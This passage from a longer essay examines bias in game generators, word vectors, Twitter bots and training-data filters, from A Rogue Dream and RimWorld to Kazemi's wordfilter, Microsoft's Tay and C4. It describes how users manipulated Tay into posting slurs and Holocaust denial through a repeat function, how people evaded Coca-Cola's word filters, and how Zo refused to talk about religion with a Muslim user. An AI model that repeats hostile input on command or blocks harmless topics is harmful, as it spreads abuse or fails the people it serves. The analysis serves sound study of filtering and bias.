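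Dalrymple and colleagues cite earlier work on verifying software, generating correct programs and automated planning, and they trace the three-part design to a problem-solving program from 1961. They cite neither answer set programming nor any research on games, so guaranteed safe AI is a *parallel* to *Refraction*. Constrained decoding is also a *parallel*, with no documented link to the game. The three probably resemble each other because they could all draw on older research on logic and formal languages.

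## Bias from web data and from hand-written rules: A Rogue Dream and RimWorld

The designers of *Refraction* could write down everything their generator needed to know about fractions, but nobody could do that for doctors, cats or musicians. In 2013 Michael Cook, who also made ANGELINA, built *A Rogue Dream*, a game that got such knowledge from the web and picked up prejudices along with it. The developer of *RimWorld* wrote its rules by hand, and assumptions in those rules caused problems.

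### Last night, I dreamt I was a doctor

Cook made the first version of *A Rogue Dream* for a competition to write a dungeon-exploration game in seven days. Cook and Colton (2014) describe a rebuilt version. The game opens with the words "Last night, I dreamt I was a..." and the player types a noun to finish the sentence. The player explores a grid, fighting or avoiding enemies and collecting items that restore health, until they find the exit. The noun determines what the enemies, the items and the exit are.

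The game relies on Google milking, a technique of Tony Veale's. When someone starts typing a question, Google's search box suggests endings based on what other people have searched for. If "why do doctors" brings up "wear white coats", the program treats it as a fact that doctors wear white coats. The reasoning is that people who ask why something happens believe that it does. They usually do, but they may be mistaken.

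The program builds a game in five steps:

1. It makes the noun plural and puts it into a question, such as "why do doctors".
2. It adds a verb for each thing it needs: "hate", "hurt" or "destroy" for enemies, "have", "wear" or "eat" for items, and "need", "love" or "like" for the goal.
3. It picks one of Google's suggestions at random for each.
4. It searches for pictures of the chosen things and shrinks them into tiny icons.
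5. It looks for verbs it knows, to give the player a special ability. "Shoot", "throw" and "fire" all produce an attack that works at a distance. If it finds no match, it picks an ability at random and names it after one of the suggestions.

Phillips and colleagues, including Cook, give the example of a player who enters "doctor" and might carry a White Coat and have an ability called Say Stat. The enemies might be pharmacists, because Google suggests that doctors hate them. A cat fights drops of water, eats grass and looks for a cardboard box. A musician fights pictures of the saxophonist Kenny G, regains health from long hair and tries to reach drugs.

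The musician is funny because it is a stereotype. The program could not distinguish that kind of stereotype from a vicious one, because it received both as popular searches.

Cook and Colton tried 30 words from lists of animals, jobs and countries. The program found every element it needed for 60 percent of the words, and was missing at most one for 96 percent. The curation coefficient, the share of results they judged good enough to show somebody, was 66 percent. They blamed the rest on bugs, misleading pictures and bizarre suggestions. The trial provides little evidence about offensive output, because it used no list of genders, religions or ethnic groups.

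### The same method applied to women and men

Outside that trial, the game did much worse. During testing, it produced a number of racist and sexist games alongside the harmless ones about doctors and cows. Phillips and colleagues report that a player who entered "woman" might get the ability to have an affair. In one game, the player was a man, the enemies were women, and the special ability was rape. Other games linked races with favourite foods.

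A search box presents an ugly suggestion as a question, but *A Rogue Dream* turned it into a rule of the game. If the suggestions described one group as hating another, the player had to fight the hated group. The program also chose each element separately, so it could put together a scene that nobody had searched for. A blocklist could have removed the name of the ability, but the game would still have cast women as the enemy, because "man" and "woman" are ordinary words that a blocklist would not catch.

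Testing could not rule out offensive games either, because the search results kept changing. Entering "journalist" produced Syria as an enemy in early 2013 and newsrooms by mid-2014. A noun that gave a harmless game one month might give an offensive one the next, with no change to the program.

Cook and Colton acknowledged in 2014 that the information was often "tainted by popular belief, misconception, stereotype and prejudice". They treated this mostly as an interesting property of the data. One player had compared the game to playing against the internet, and Cook and Colton suggested building puzzles around guessing what the internet would think. Two years later, Cook and three co-authors were much more critical.

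### Popularity and apparent neutrality

Phillips and colleagues argue that the offensive games resulted from a flaw in the design, which treated the most popular searches as useful knowledge about what a woman or a doctor is. Removing every offensive result would not fix this flaw, because the program would still equate popularity with truth. They cite earlier research that linked Google's suggestions to the spread of harmful stereotypes for much the same reason.

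This part of the argument is convincing. *A Rogue Dream* used search suggestions as facts, when they are only good evidence of what people ask. But the objection applies less to a game that presents its material as gossip. If *A Rogue Dream* had told players they would be exploring what people type into Google, the same results would have been closer to satire, although some would still have been unfit to show anyone.

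Phillips and colleagues also argue that a machine can make a stereotype more believable. People hesitate to call a computer biased because it has no feelings, so they may take its associations as the result of impartial logic. This is plausible, but the researchers report no experiment testing whether players believed a stereotype more when a program produced it. The player who compared the game to the internet seems to have understood where its ideas came from.

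Cook made a related point in *Can Computers Be Feminists?* (Smith, Short and colleagues), which collects remarks from a 2015 panel. People read intentions into software even when they know it has none, so in Cook's view a generator's politics are there if a player sees them. Gillian Smith added that a designer who is surprised by bad output can't just blame the machine. Together, these views leave the designer, the only person in a position to change the program, responsible for meanings that neither they nor the program intended.

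### ANGELINA and the names of programs

The same paper examines how people judge a program's authority, using ANGELINA as its main example. Cook wanted people to take ANGELINA seriously as a game designer in its own right, but its games had crude graphics. Phillips and colleagues suggest that ANGELINA's struggle for recognition could be read as mocking what women and other outsiders go through in a field dominated by men. They also see a more hopeful reading, in which players who learn to appreciate its odd games become more open to unconventional human designers.

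They compare four programs. ELIZA, an early chatbot named after Eliza Doolittle, and ANGELINA have feminine names and a reputation as amateurs. Racter, which supposedly wrote a book, and the Director, which controls the pace of the shooter *Left 4 Dead*, have neutral names and a reputation as experts. Racter kept some admirers even after people learned that its creator had heavily edited the book.

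Four programs are too few to show that the names made the difference, especially since the programs did different jobs and ELIZA was much older than the others. Phillips and colleagues leave open whether the pattern is a coincidence. The comparison is more useful as a warning that people judge a program, and decide how far to trust its output, partly by how its makers present it.

### A database built by volunteers

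A designer who no longer trusts search suggestions might instead use ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts for software, such as that a teacher is associated with children. Members of the public contributed many of these facts. Cook and Colton contrasted their live searches with "static, filtered corpora" such as ConceptNet, which they expected to be more reliable but narrower. Cook later discussed ConceptNet and A Rogue Dream in a 2017 book chapter on the ethics of procedural generation.

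The filtering had missed a good deal. For *A Proceduralist View on Diversity in Games*, Smith (2016) looked up "woman" and found that the database described a woman as a female person, with a sexual insult, and as something used for sex. It also said that women are equal to men and can think. A generator that picked one of these at random could have produced an insult or a compliment. One real program, QuestBrowser, used chains of ConceptNet's associations to suggest story ideas to game designers.

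ConceptNet's developers worked on false or abusive facts and, separately, on a problem in its word vectors, which are much harder to inspect. In 2017 they filtered out some harmful claims from "disruptive or confused" contributors, and in 2020 they announced more filtering after people noticed offensive associations.

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. A program computes the numbers from huge amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. These lists can encode prejudice even though no single number in them is offensive. Robyn Speer, who works on ConceptNet, demonstrated this in July 2017 in ConceptNet's *How to make a racist AI without really trying*.

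Speer followed a common method for judging whether a piece of writing is positive or negative. Speer started with word vectors that other researchers had computed from web pages, then trained a simple classifier on lists of positive and negative words. The classifier correctly labeled 95 percent of the words held back for testing. The program scored a sentence by averaging the scores of its words.

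It gave "Let's go get Italian food" a score of 2.04. Replacing "Italian" with "Chinese" lowered the score to 1.41, and "Mexican" lowered it to 0.39. "My name is Emily" scored 2.23 and "My name is Shaniqua" scored −0.47. The training lists didn't mention Mexican food or anyone's name. Speer had seen the same effect in an analysis of restaurant reviews, which ranked Mexican restaurants too low.

### Measuring the bias and reducing it

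To measure the problem, Speer scored about 150 first names that are common among white, Black, Hispanic and Muslim people, mostly in the United States. Speer then calculated the F-statistic, which compares how much the scores vary between groups with how much they vary within each group. It would be around 1 if the groups differed only by chance.

| Word vectors | Accuracy on positive and negative words | F-statistic for names |
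|---|---|---|
| GloVe, from web pages | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, from Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
| ConceptNet's, after de-biasing | 97.5% | 3.8 |

News articles produced a slightly worse result than the open web, so choosing a respectable source did not solve the problem. ConceptNet's vectors did much better, though a difference between the groups remained.

Speer's method built on one by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had tried to remove gender bias from word vectors. They first found the direction in which words such as "he" and "she" differ. Let g be a vector of length 1 in that direction and v the vector for a word that should be neutral, such as "doctor". The corrected vector is

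v′ = v − (v · g)g

Here v · g measures how far the word's vector extends in the direction of g, and the formula subtracts that much. For example, if each word had only two numbers and the first represented gender, "doctor" would move from (0.3, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). The second number, which might represent something about medicine, would stay the same. Speer extended the approach to several kinds of prejudice at once.

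Speer concluded that there was no trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The table shows only that the less biased vectors can also be the more accurate ones. Besides the correction, ConceptNet's vectors differed from the others by drawing on its database of facts, which may explain their higher accuracy. The names were also part of ConceptNet's own routine checks, so the result may make its vectors look somewhat better than they are. Speer did not claim to have solved the problem, and said it would have been wrong to adjust the settings until the remaining bias disappeared from the chart.

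In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed why such caution was necessary. They examined word vectors after corrections for gender bias and found that words with the same stereotype still clustered together, even though the corrections had removed the part of the bias that the usual test measured. "Nurse", for example, might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it would still be near other jobs that people associate with women, and a program could pick up the stereotype from those neighbours.

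### Bias without any data

A generator can be biased without being trained on data. Phillips and colleagues give the examples of a character creator that makes mostly white faces, a name generator that makes mostly masculine names, and a tombstone generator that limits which genders can be buried together as couples. As with the male blacksmiths, a generator conveys a message through what it makes often, rarely or never.

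According to Smith, this can happen both in the material a designer supplies, such as the available body parts, and in the procedure that combines them. A character generator with no wheelchair among its parts will never make a wheelchair user. If a generator has one wheelchair and nine pairs of standing legs, and picks among them at random, about one character in ten will use a wheelchair.

Suppose an artist then draws ten more pairs of legs to make the game more varied. There are now 20 options, so the share of wheelchair users falls to one in 20, even though nobody made a decision about disability. Each group's share depends on how many drawings the artist happened to make, so choosing at random isn't neutral, though it may look that way.

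Ignoring a difference can also cause problems. In the role-playing game *Fable*, a character who wears a skirt may hear bystanders admire their "trousers". Smith takes this as a sign of the assumptions the developers built into the game.

Tanya Short, a game designer and another of the paper's authors, wanted gender to affect more than appearance. Short complained on the 2015 panel that in most games gender changes a character's body and pronouns but not how others treat them. *The Sims* simulates social life in detail but has no sexism. *RimWorld*'s designer did make the hard decisions that Short thought designers were avoiding by leaving players to supply the meaning.

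### Romance in RimWorld

In Tynan Sylvester's *RimWorld*, the player looks after a few colonists stranded on a distant planet. The game generates the colonists and simulates their friendships, feuds and romances, and the player does not choose whom the colonists fall in love with.

In 2016, while the game was still in development, Claudia Lo examined its romance rules for the website Rock Paper Shotgun. Lo worked from decompiled code, which is a finished program that a tool has turned back into something people can read. The code treated men and women differently in several ways:

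- Men were much more likely than women to start a romance.
- Every man was attracted only to women or only to men, so there were no bisexual men. Women who were not gay could still be attracted to other women, so strictly speaking there were no straight women.
- A man could go on finding women in their twenties attractive however old he was, while women tended to lose interest in men much younger than themselves.

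A player would have had difficulty working this out. A colony might contain three or four men, and it wouldn't seem odd if none of them was bisexual. If one man kept pestering one woman, it would look like a story about those two people, but the code showed that the same thing would tend to happen in every colony.

Sylvester objected strongly to the article. He said that the romance system was rough and unfinished, that some of the differences reflected research on how men and women behave, and that showing something in a game does not mean approving of it.

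The last point is fair, because a game about desperate people on a lawless planet can depict unequal behaviour, as a novel can. The appeal to research is weaker, because research on averages can at most justify a difference in rates. Bisexual men may be less common than bisexual women in some surveys, but they exist, and the code gave them a probability of zero, whether or not Sylvester meant to imply that there are none.

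Later versions of *RimWorld* have traits that make a character of either sex bisexual or asexual. This removed the clearest error, but someone still had to decide how often each trait should appear.

A few months before Lo's article, Smith had suggested a more flexible approach, in which a game stores aspects of identity on sliding scales instead of as a choice between two values. In *RimWorld*, each colonist could have separate numbers for their attraction to men, their attraction to women and their willingness to make the first move. Men and women could still differ on average, as Sylvester wanted, though a designer would still have to pick the averages. Their ranges would overlap, and no kind of person would be impossible.

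### Finding the fault and fixing it

The bias in *A Rogue Dream* was easier to find than the bias in *RimWorld*. Anyone could type in "woman" and see the result within minutes, without knowing how to program. In *RimWorld*, finding it required either a large sample of characters or reading the code. Smith suggested using expressive range charts with measurements chosen to expose unintended bias. A chart of who proposed to whom in 10,000 romances would have shown the difference between men and women.

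The bias in *RimWorld* was easier to fix than the bias in *A Rogue Dream*. Lo could identify the rules responsible, and Sylvester could change them. Cook could not edit what millions of people had typed into Google, so he could only block particular words, as Darius Kazemi did for Twitter bots, or switch to another source, which would have its own biases. A correction to *RimWorld* also stays in place, whereas Cook's data could change again the following week.

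However, a rule is easy to fix only if its author agrees that it is wrong. Sylvester and Lo could read the same line of code and disagree about whether it expressed a prejudice, a simplification or a fact about people. Hardly anyone would defend the worst output of *A Rogue Dream*, so the argument about that game was over how to stop such output.

Phillips and colleagues hoped that programs would eventually do some of this work themselves. ANGELINA could already estimate the mood of a news article, and they thought systems that recognise racist and sexist moods were "within reach". Such a program would criticise its own work, accept criticism from others and revise the result. Until then, they wanted designers to work with people trained to notice these problems, because few programmers had that training. One difficulty with the plan is that a program would probably have to learn what racism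 looks like from data or rules supplied by people.

### Language models that know the right answer

Large language models combine the two sources of bias. They learn from web text, as Speer's word vectors did, and their developers then train them further with RLHF or written principles. This further training has made openly prejudiced answers much rarer, but it has not removed the associations the models learned from the web.

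Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues tested this in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations* (2025), using eight models trained to avoid prejudice. Such models usually answer no when asked directly whether women are worse at management, so the researchers tested them indirectly. In one test, they gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and asked it to put one beside each word in a list about home and work. The models tended to put Julia beside the home words and Ben beside the work words. They showed similar patterns for race, religion and health, and these associations helped to predict which person a model would choose for a task.

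Like Google milking, the indirect test collects associations without checking whether they are true, and it brings out stereotypes that a direct question might not. Cook's program used the associations to build a game, while Bai and colleagues used them to examine the model.

Developers also use language models to play whole groups of characters, which is much closer to *RimWorld*. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), Li, Liu and Feng gave model-driven characters different genders and races and had them solve problems together or try to persuade one another. Characters were more easily swayed by others who shared their identity. They also trusted men and white people less, the opposite of what simply copying old prejudices would produce. A developer who checked only for familiar stereotypes would have missed this bias. Training against prejudice may have overcorrected, but the study doesn't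 establish the cause.

A group can also develop a bias that its members do not show individually. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli demonstrated this in 2025 with groups of language models that had to agree on a name for something. Each model interacted with one other at a time and earned a reward if both picked the same name. The groups settled on shared names without central direction, and sometimes strongly favoured certain names even when a model asked alone had no preference. The names were arbitrary, not stereotypes about people, but the result suggests that testing each character before a game starts would not be enough, because some bias may arise only once the characters interact.

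Lo could trace unequal romances in *RimWorld* to particular rules, which a colony of language models does not have. Its developer might instruct the characters to treat everyone equally, but would then have to run many colonies and count the outcomes to see whether the instruction worked.

### Fourteen citations

Few researchers built on the feminist critique of generators. By mid-2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications and their references, listed 14 citations of the 2016 paper by Phillips and colleagues. Crossref misses some citations, but 14 is a small number for a paper that dealt with biased web data and automated self-criticism years before they became central problems for AI companies. No work citing it has turned up in research on aligning language models.

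Even researchers in the same field overlooked Cook's work with Phillips. The 2023 review of game AI ethics by Melhart and colleagues covers biased generators and cites two other works by Cook, the 2017 chapter and a later paper, but not this one. It cites research on language models as evidence that generated text can contain gender stereotypes. The review focuses more on how companies model their players. For example, it uses the case of an autistic boy whom Xbox Live labelled a cheater to show how automated systems can fail people who don't behave as expected.

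Cook's later paper, *The Social Responsibility of Game AI* (2021), argues that game AI researchers had gained funding, press attention and influence with governments and large technology companies, and that this privileged position brought responsibilities. Cook's concern had widened from what a generator might output to what the whole field was helping to build.

Melhart and colleagues mention alignment only in a closing remark, where they wonder how training on video games might affect the ethics of a superintelligence. They don't connect alignment to the biased generators discussed earlier in the same review. The two subjects had developed separately. Speer's work drew on research into word vectors, including a 2017 study in *Science* that supplied names for the test. Later studies of language models, including that of Bai and colleagues, belong to the same line of research, which did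 not depend on *A Rogue Dream*.

The critique of popular data is therefore a *parallel*. So is the hope for programs that criticise their own work, since AI developers later trained language models to do this without drawing on the 2016 paper. Lo's reading of *RimWorld* loosely *parallels* how outsiders now examine the principles that AI companies publish for their models. Those principles are easier to read than decompiled code but less informative, because a model may not follow them, whereas the game's code determines what a colonist does.

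## Twitter bot makers' rules and Microsoft's Tay

The hobbyists who made Twitter bots could not control the headlines, dictionaries and tweets their bots used, just as Michael Cook could not change what people typed into Google. But they could check each sentence before posting it. Darius Kazemi, an internet artist and one of the best-known bot makers, kept copying the same file of banned words from one bot to the next. In September 2013 he released it as a free module called wordfilter, which other bot makers could add to their programs with a few lines of code.

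### A list that blocks Pakistan

In *New npm package for bot-makers*, Kazemi (2013) explained that he didn't want his bots to say anything he wouldn't say himself. His wordfilter package therefore blocks a list of mostly racist, sexist and ableist words. The list leaves out ordinary swearing, which Kazemi didn't mind.

The module uses substring matching, which looks for each banned word anywhere in the text, including inside longer words. It blocks "homogenous" because of the first four letters, and "Pakistan" because its first four letters are a British insult for South Asians.

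Kazemi chose substring matching on purpose because people keep making new insults by joining old ones to other words, and he could not add them all as they appeared. Substring matching produces more false positives, where the filter blocks something harmless, but fewer false negatives, where it lets something harmful through. The false positives mattered little to Kazemi because a bot that loses a sentence about Pakistan can generate another immediately, and nobody is waiting for the blocked one.

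In *Let's Talk About Race*, Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) object that blocking the word "Pakistan" makes the people of a whole country, and their relatives abroad, invisible. They also point out that a slur can be an attack from one speaker and a reclaimed word from another, and that no list can capture the difference. Their first objection applies more to chatbots than to Kazemi's bots, because someone who tells a chatbot that they grew up in Pakistan is waiting for an answer, and the program can't just change the subject.

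The npm module *this-is-probably-ok-to-say* adds more banned words to Kazemi's wordfilter, along with phrases whose words are harmless only when separated, such as "electric chair". Some of the banned words were names for groups of people, and the bot maker who wrote the module also wondered whether blocking them was "effectively erasing these groups" from the bots' world.

The module has a gentler check for some of these names. It keeps a separate list of sensitive words, such as religions and ethnicities, and rejects a sentence containing one only if a sentiment program also scores the sentence as very negative. This is an improvement because a bot can still mention Muslims in other sentences, but it depends on the sentiment program being fair. Robyn Speer's classifier, which gave a sentence a lower score for containing the word "Mexican", would have blocked some harmless mentions of Mexicans.

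### A cruel joke made of harmless words

Kazemi's bot Two Headlines took a headline from Google News and replaced its subject with the subject of another. For example, a headline about the Pope making Mother Teresa a saint might become one about Microsoft being made a saint. Professional news sites don't print slurs in headlines, so Kazemi thought the bot would hardly need a filter.

Sometimes, however, it put a man's name into a headline about a woman, writing, for example, that Bruce Willis looked stunning in her red carpet dress. Some followers loved these jokes, but Kazemi hated them because they relied on the idea that a man in a dress is ridiculous, which insults trans people. Wordfilter could not catch these jokes because every word in them was harmless.

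Kazemi (2015), in *Transphobic joke detection*, estimated that about one joke in 200 was of this kind, or one every couple of weeks. A person who read a thousand of the bot's jokes would therefore expect to find about five. Kazemi had known about the problem for some time, and the hard part was describing it to a program. His solution had three steps:

1. Take the first word of the old subject and the first word of the new one, and assume that both are first names.
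2. Look up each name in data from the United States and Britain that gives the probability that its owner is male or female.
3. If one name is clearly male and the other clearly female, discard the joke and make another.

The check ignores the rest of the headline, so it would keep Bruce Willis out of a story about Hillary Clinton's tax plans as well as one about her clothes. If three quarters of the people in the news were men, three eighths of all swaps between two people (2 × 3/4 × 1/4) would put a man in a woman's place or the reverse. The program once refused to swap "Star Wars" with "Sean Combs" because Star is a woman's name. Kazemi said he would happily throw away ten jokes that might be good to stop one that was definitely bad; losing those eleven from a batch of 200 would still leave 189.

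The check also misses some cases. A headline that uses only a surname probably gets through, because the check relies on a first name. Kazemi called it a partial solution that made sense only for this bot, and apologised to trans people for the jokes the bot had already posted.

The name data has only two genders, as Kazemi acknowledged in a discussion that Autostraddle published in April 2016. Names such as Casey, which the data can't confidently assign to either, pass the check. But if the data lists a trans woman's name as male, the program would not swap her with any other woman. A check meant to spare trans people could therefore remove some of them from the bot's jokes. Allison Parrish, a poet and bot maker also in the discussion, was still grateful for the check, because without it Parrish could not have been in the bot's audience.

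### What bot makers expected of one another

The bot makers had been discussing such problems for years. The programme for their 2013 summit included a session by Kazemi on the ethics of making bots (Tiny Subversions, 2013). Martin O'Leary later wrote down the community's ideas in *Ethical bot-making* and said that none of them was particularly original.

O'Leary's main principle is that a bot's maker is responsible for whatever it does, even if the maker has invented a character for it. Someone who deliberately misuses a bot is also responsible, but this doesn't excuse a maker who never considered that people might misuse it.

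Automation also makes small mistakes much worse. A person who makes a bad joke can notice and stop, but a bot may repeat it hundreds of times a day for years. The bot Robot J McCarthy replied to people who mentioned communism or socialism with put-downs in the style of a 1950s anti-communist. It sent about two and a half million tweets. Everyone O'Leary had come across found it at least annoying, and many people felt harassed.

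Leonard Richardson's essay *Bots Should Punch Up* applies to bots the comedy rule that jokes should target people with more status than the joker. O'Leary adds that this is hard to judge for a bot because its status is unclear. A joke that is fine coming from a particular person may sound quite different coming from an anonymous program.

In the Autostraddle discussion, Parrish suggested that makers ask who gets to be in the audience. Parrish said that if they don't ask, the answer will always be people just like them. Kazemi compared this to ordinary engineering, saying that an engineer who asks whether a device will work in freezing weather can also ask how a disabled person would feel on seeing it.

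Makers were also supposed to watch their bots and delete anything bad. Rob Dubbin did this constantly for Olivia Taters, a bot that talked like a teenager. He would install a filter and "then she'd find something to say that got around it" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). The bot replied only to its followers, which limited the damage.

If none of this was enough, the maker could give up the idea. Parker Higgins wanted to make a bot out of old sheet music that the New York Public Library had digitised, but he found that much of the music was extremely racist and scrapped the project (Higgins, 2016, *Making ethical bots, over at Motherboard*). O'Leary defends this choice against people who say that some harm is unavoidable, arguing that the maker can often avoid it by not making the bot.

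Nobody measured whether bots made under these rules did less harm than others. The rules also suited people with small projects and no deadlines, such as Higgins, who gave up an idea that no employer had paid for.

### Sixteen hours of Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The chatbot was designed to talk like a 19-year-old American woman and entertain people aged 18 to 24. Microsoft already had a very popular chatbot in China, XiaoIce, and wanted to see whether a similar one would succeed in a different culture. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019), Microsoft built Tay from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians.

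In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, described the company's precautions: extensive filtering, studies with varied groups of users, and stress tests. Tay also had prepared answers for a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, a Black man whom a New York police officer had put in a chokehold.

Users soon discovered that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to. People on the message board 4chan and elsewhere encouraged one another to send it the most offensive things they could think of. Tay posted tweets denying the Holocaust and, as Ingram (2016) reported, insulting a well-known female game developer. It sent more than 96,000 tweets in 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline and deleted the worst of them.

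Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. The company first said that some responses were inappropriate because Tay was still learning. It then blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", in a statement quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March, Lee apologised and accepted full responsibility, though he still described a coordinated attack on a weakness that Microsoft had overlooked. He did not say what the weakness was. Five days later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and the bot tweeted about drugs until the company shut it down again.

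It is still unclear how much Tay learned from its attackers, because Microsoft never published enough detail. Reason (2016) reported that Tay used their remarks when it answered other people, as well as repeating them on command. One of Tay's developers had told BuzzFeed that it got smarter the more people talked to it. But Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, doubted that it had learned anything after its release. He traced one apparently witty reply to an almost identical tweet from a month earlier, and concluded that many of the worst replies had come from the training data, though he didn't count them. Both accounts may be partly right.

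Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If Tay picked up new habits from its users, somebody needed to approve what it learned, as happened with another chatbot, Mitsuku. Mind Matters (2018) quotes an interview in which the chief executive of Mitsuku's company said that people from 4chan had organised several attempts to corrupt the chatbot and failed. If the training data was bad, Microsoft needed to clean it. Neither measure would have stopped Tay from repeating a sentence on request.

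### Which tweets a blocklist would have stopped

On the day of Lee's apology, the website Motherboard published Sarah Jeong's *How to Make a Bot That Isn't Racist*, in which several bot makers reacted to Tay with disbelief. In *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*, Rosenberg (2016) quotes the bot maker thricedotted's complaint that Microsoft had "put in absolutely no safeguards". According to Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*, Higgins said it was easy to stop a robot from using slurs: "You just add one more line."

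Thricedotted was wrong about the safeguards, if Lee's account is accurate, but slurs did get through. Either the filter did not check repeated text or its list was poor. Higgins's extra line would have prevented that part of the scandal. It would have done less about the rest:

| What Tay did | Would a blocklist have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| Repeated slurs on command | Yes, if they were on the list |
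| Praised Hitler by name | Yes, if the list included names as well as insults |
| Answered "It was made up" when someone asked whether the Holocaust happened | No, because the answer contains no suspicious word |
| Wrote "swag" on a picture of Hitler | No, because the trouble is in the picture |

A filter could have caught the third case by checking the question as well as the answer. Microsoft used something like this for Tay's successor, Zo, but it led to the Pakistan problem in conversation, where it hurts the person who most needs an answer. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin tested Zo for Quartz in 2018. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied, Zo replied sympathetically. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion.

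The bot makers' other rules might have helped more than the list. According to a message that Exolymph reproduced, Parrish got an unrequested reply from Tay after sharing somebody else's tweet that mentioned its account. If Tay had answered only its followers, as Olivia Taters did, it would have bothered fewer bystanders, though its attackers could still have collected offensive screenshots. Dubbin was also amazed that anyone would let a bot tweet so fast. At 6,000 tweets an hour, with five seconds to read each one, Microsoft would have needed eight or nine people reading at all times. It could have afforded them, or it could have slowed Tay down.

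Alex Champandard, who ran a bot that painted pictures, thought the problem was less simple. He told Popular Science, in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, that people could make most bots that reply say something inflammatory, and that the owner could not control it. He was probably right about bots that accept any text, but Microsoft could have removed the repeat function that made the attack trivial.

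### Coca-Cola with and without its filter

Coca-Cola had made much the same mistake a year before Tay. In February 2015 it invited people to reply to unpleasant tweets with the hashtag #MakeItHappy, and its account automatically republished the text of those unpleasant tweets in the shape of something cute.

Gawker writer Caity Weaver tried a white nationalist slogan, and Coca-Cola's account tweeted it in the shape of a balloon dog. According to Read Max, former Gawker editor Max Read's newsletter, a colleague then built a bot to feed the account Hitler's *Mein Kampf* line by line. The account kept tweeting for hours. News Sniffer's *Coca-Cola pulls Twitter campaign after it was tricked into quoting Mein Kampf* reports that the last sentence it published was about Hitler's father being a conscientious civil servant, in the shape of a pirate ship. Coca-Cola ended the campaign and called Gawker's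 material appalling.

A blocklist would have helped little here, since neither the slogan nor the sentence about the civil servant contains a slur. They horrify only readers who recognise where the words come from. A person approving each picture would probably have noticed the slogan, but might easily have approved the sentence about the civil servant.

In January 2016 Coca-Cola tried again with a website where people could add captions to short clips from its advertisements, and this time it had a filter. An executive told Baker (2016, *Coca-Cola gets on board with GIFs, trolls dive in*) that the company could "screen out bad words". The filter rejected "poop" and "capitalism", according to Winkie (2016, *Coca-Cola gave millennials a 'GIF maker'*), but people found ways around it. Digiday's *Coca-Cola's GIF maker is getting trolled on Tumblr* found captions such as "diarrhea", "divorce"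 and "benghazi".

These captions made Coca-Cola look silly, but they were much milder than *Mein Kampf*. That is some evidence for the filter, though a handful of examples can't show what else people made, and nobody attacked the second campaign with a bot. Blocking the word "capitalism" is evidence against the filter, because nobody needs protection from the word and blocking it mainly protected Coca-Cola from criticism.

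Coca-Cola's other filters were also easy to evade. In 2015, after Gawker's prank, a tool for printing names on bottles refused Hitler and Osama but accepted Himmler, Goering and Usama. In 2021 a similar tool blocked "Hitler" but allowed "I am Hitler", which Kazemi's substring matching would have caught. Techdirt inferred that the filter compared some entries with the whole message, so adding any word defeated it.

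The 2021 tool also blocked "Black Lives Matter" while allowing "White Lives Matter", and blocked "Gay Pride" while allowing "I hate gays". No matching method would have fixed these results. Somebody had probably listed the first phrase of each pair as politically sensitive without thinking of its opposite. Kazemi had built his list to protect people from insults, whereas this one protected the company from controversy at the expense of the people it mentioned.

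### Cleaning the data with a list of bad words

Smerity thought Microsoft should at least have removed anything about Hitler from Tay's training data. Google researchers did something similar on a huge scale in 2019 for C4, a collection of web pages they used to train the language model T5. They discarded every page that contained any word from a public list of about 400, most of them obscene or sexual.

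In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined what this removed. They used a statistical model to estimate the dialect of each page, then compared how often the list had excluded it:

| Estimated dialect | Pages removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White American English | 6.2% |

The model had learned dialects from tweets, so it probably mislabelled some web pages, but such errors don't easily explain a difference of nearly seven to one. The list also removed an unusually high share of pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, and many of those pages were neither offensive nor sexual. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of the excluded pages by subject and found that only about 31 percent were in groups that were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, law and politics.

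Kazemi's method was much less suitable for filtering C4 than for the Twitter bots he designed it for. If it wrongly rejected a Two Headlines joke, the bot immediately generated another. In C4, a single word was enough to remove a whole page, and the remaining pages could not make up for the losses because those fell mainly on a few groups.

Replacing the list with a trained classifier doesn't necessarily solve this. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports Rebecca Dorn's finding that toxicity classifiers were more likely to misjudge tweets by non-binary users as toxic. The less often a gender group appeared, the higher its tweets scored for toxicity. The researchers think the classifiers mistake language common among queer people for abuse.

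Developers in 2025 and 2026 still use word lists, usually to choose which pages to examine more closely. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to build models with little knowledge of how to make biological weapons. They used a blocklist of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to select which ones to remove from the training data. This sharply reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without measurable harm to their other abilities, and the effect lasted through a good deal of retraining on the removed material. But a model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt.

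In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. In a trial that used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, this reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to the model's other abilities. Google, by contrast, discarded a whole page from C4 if it contained a single blocked word.

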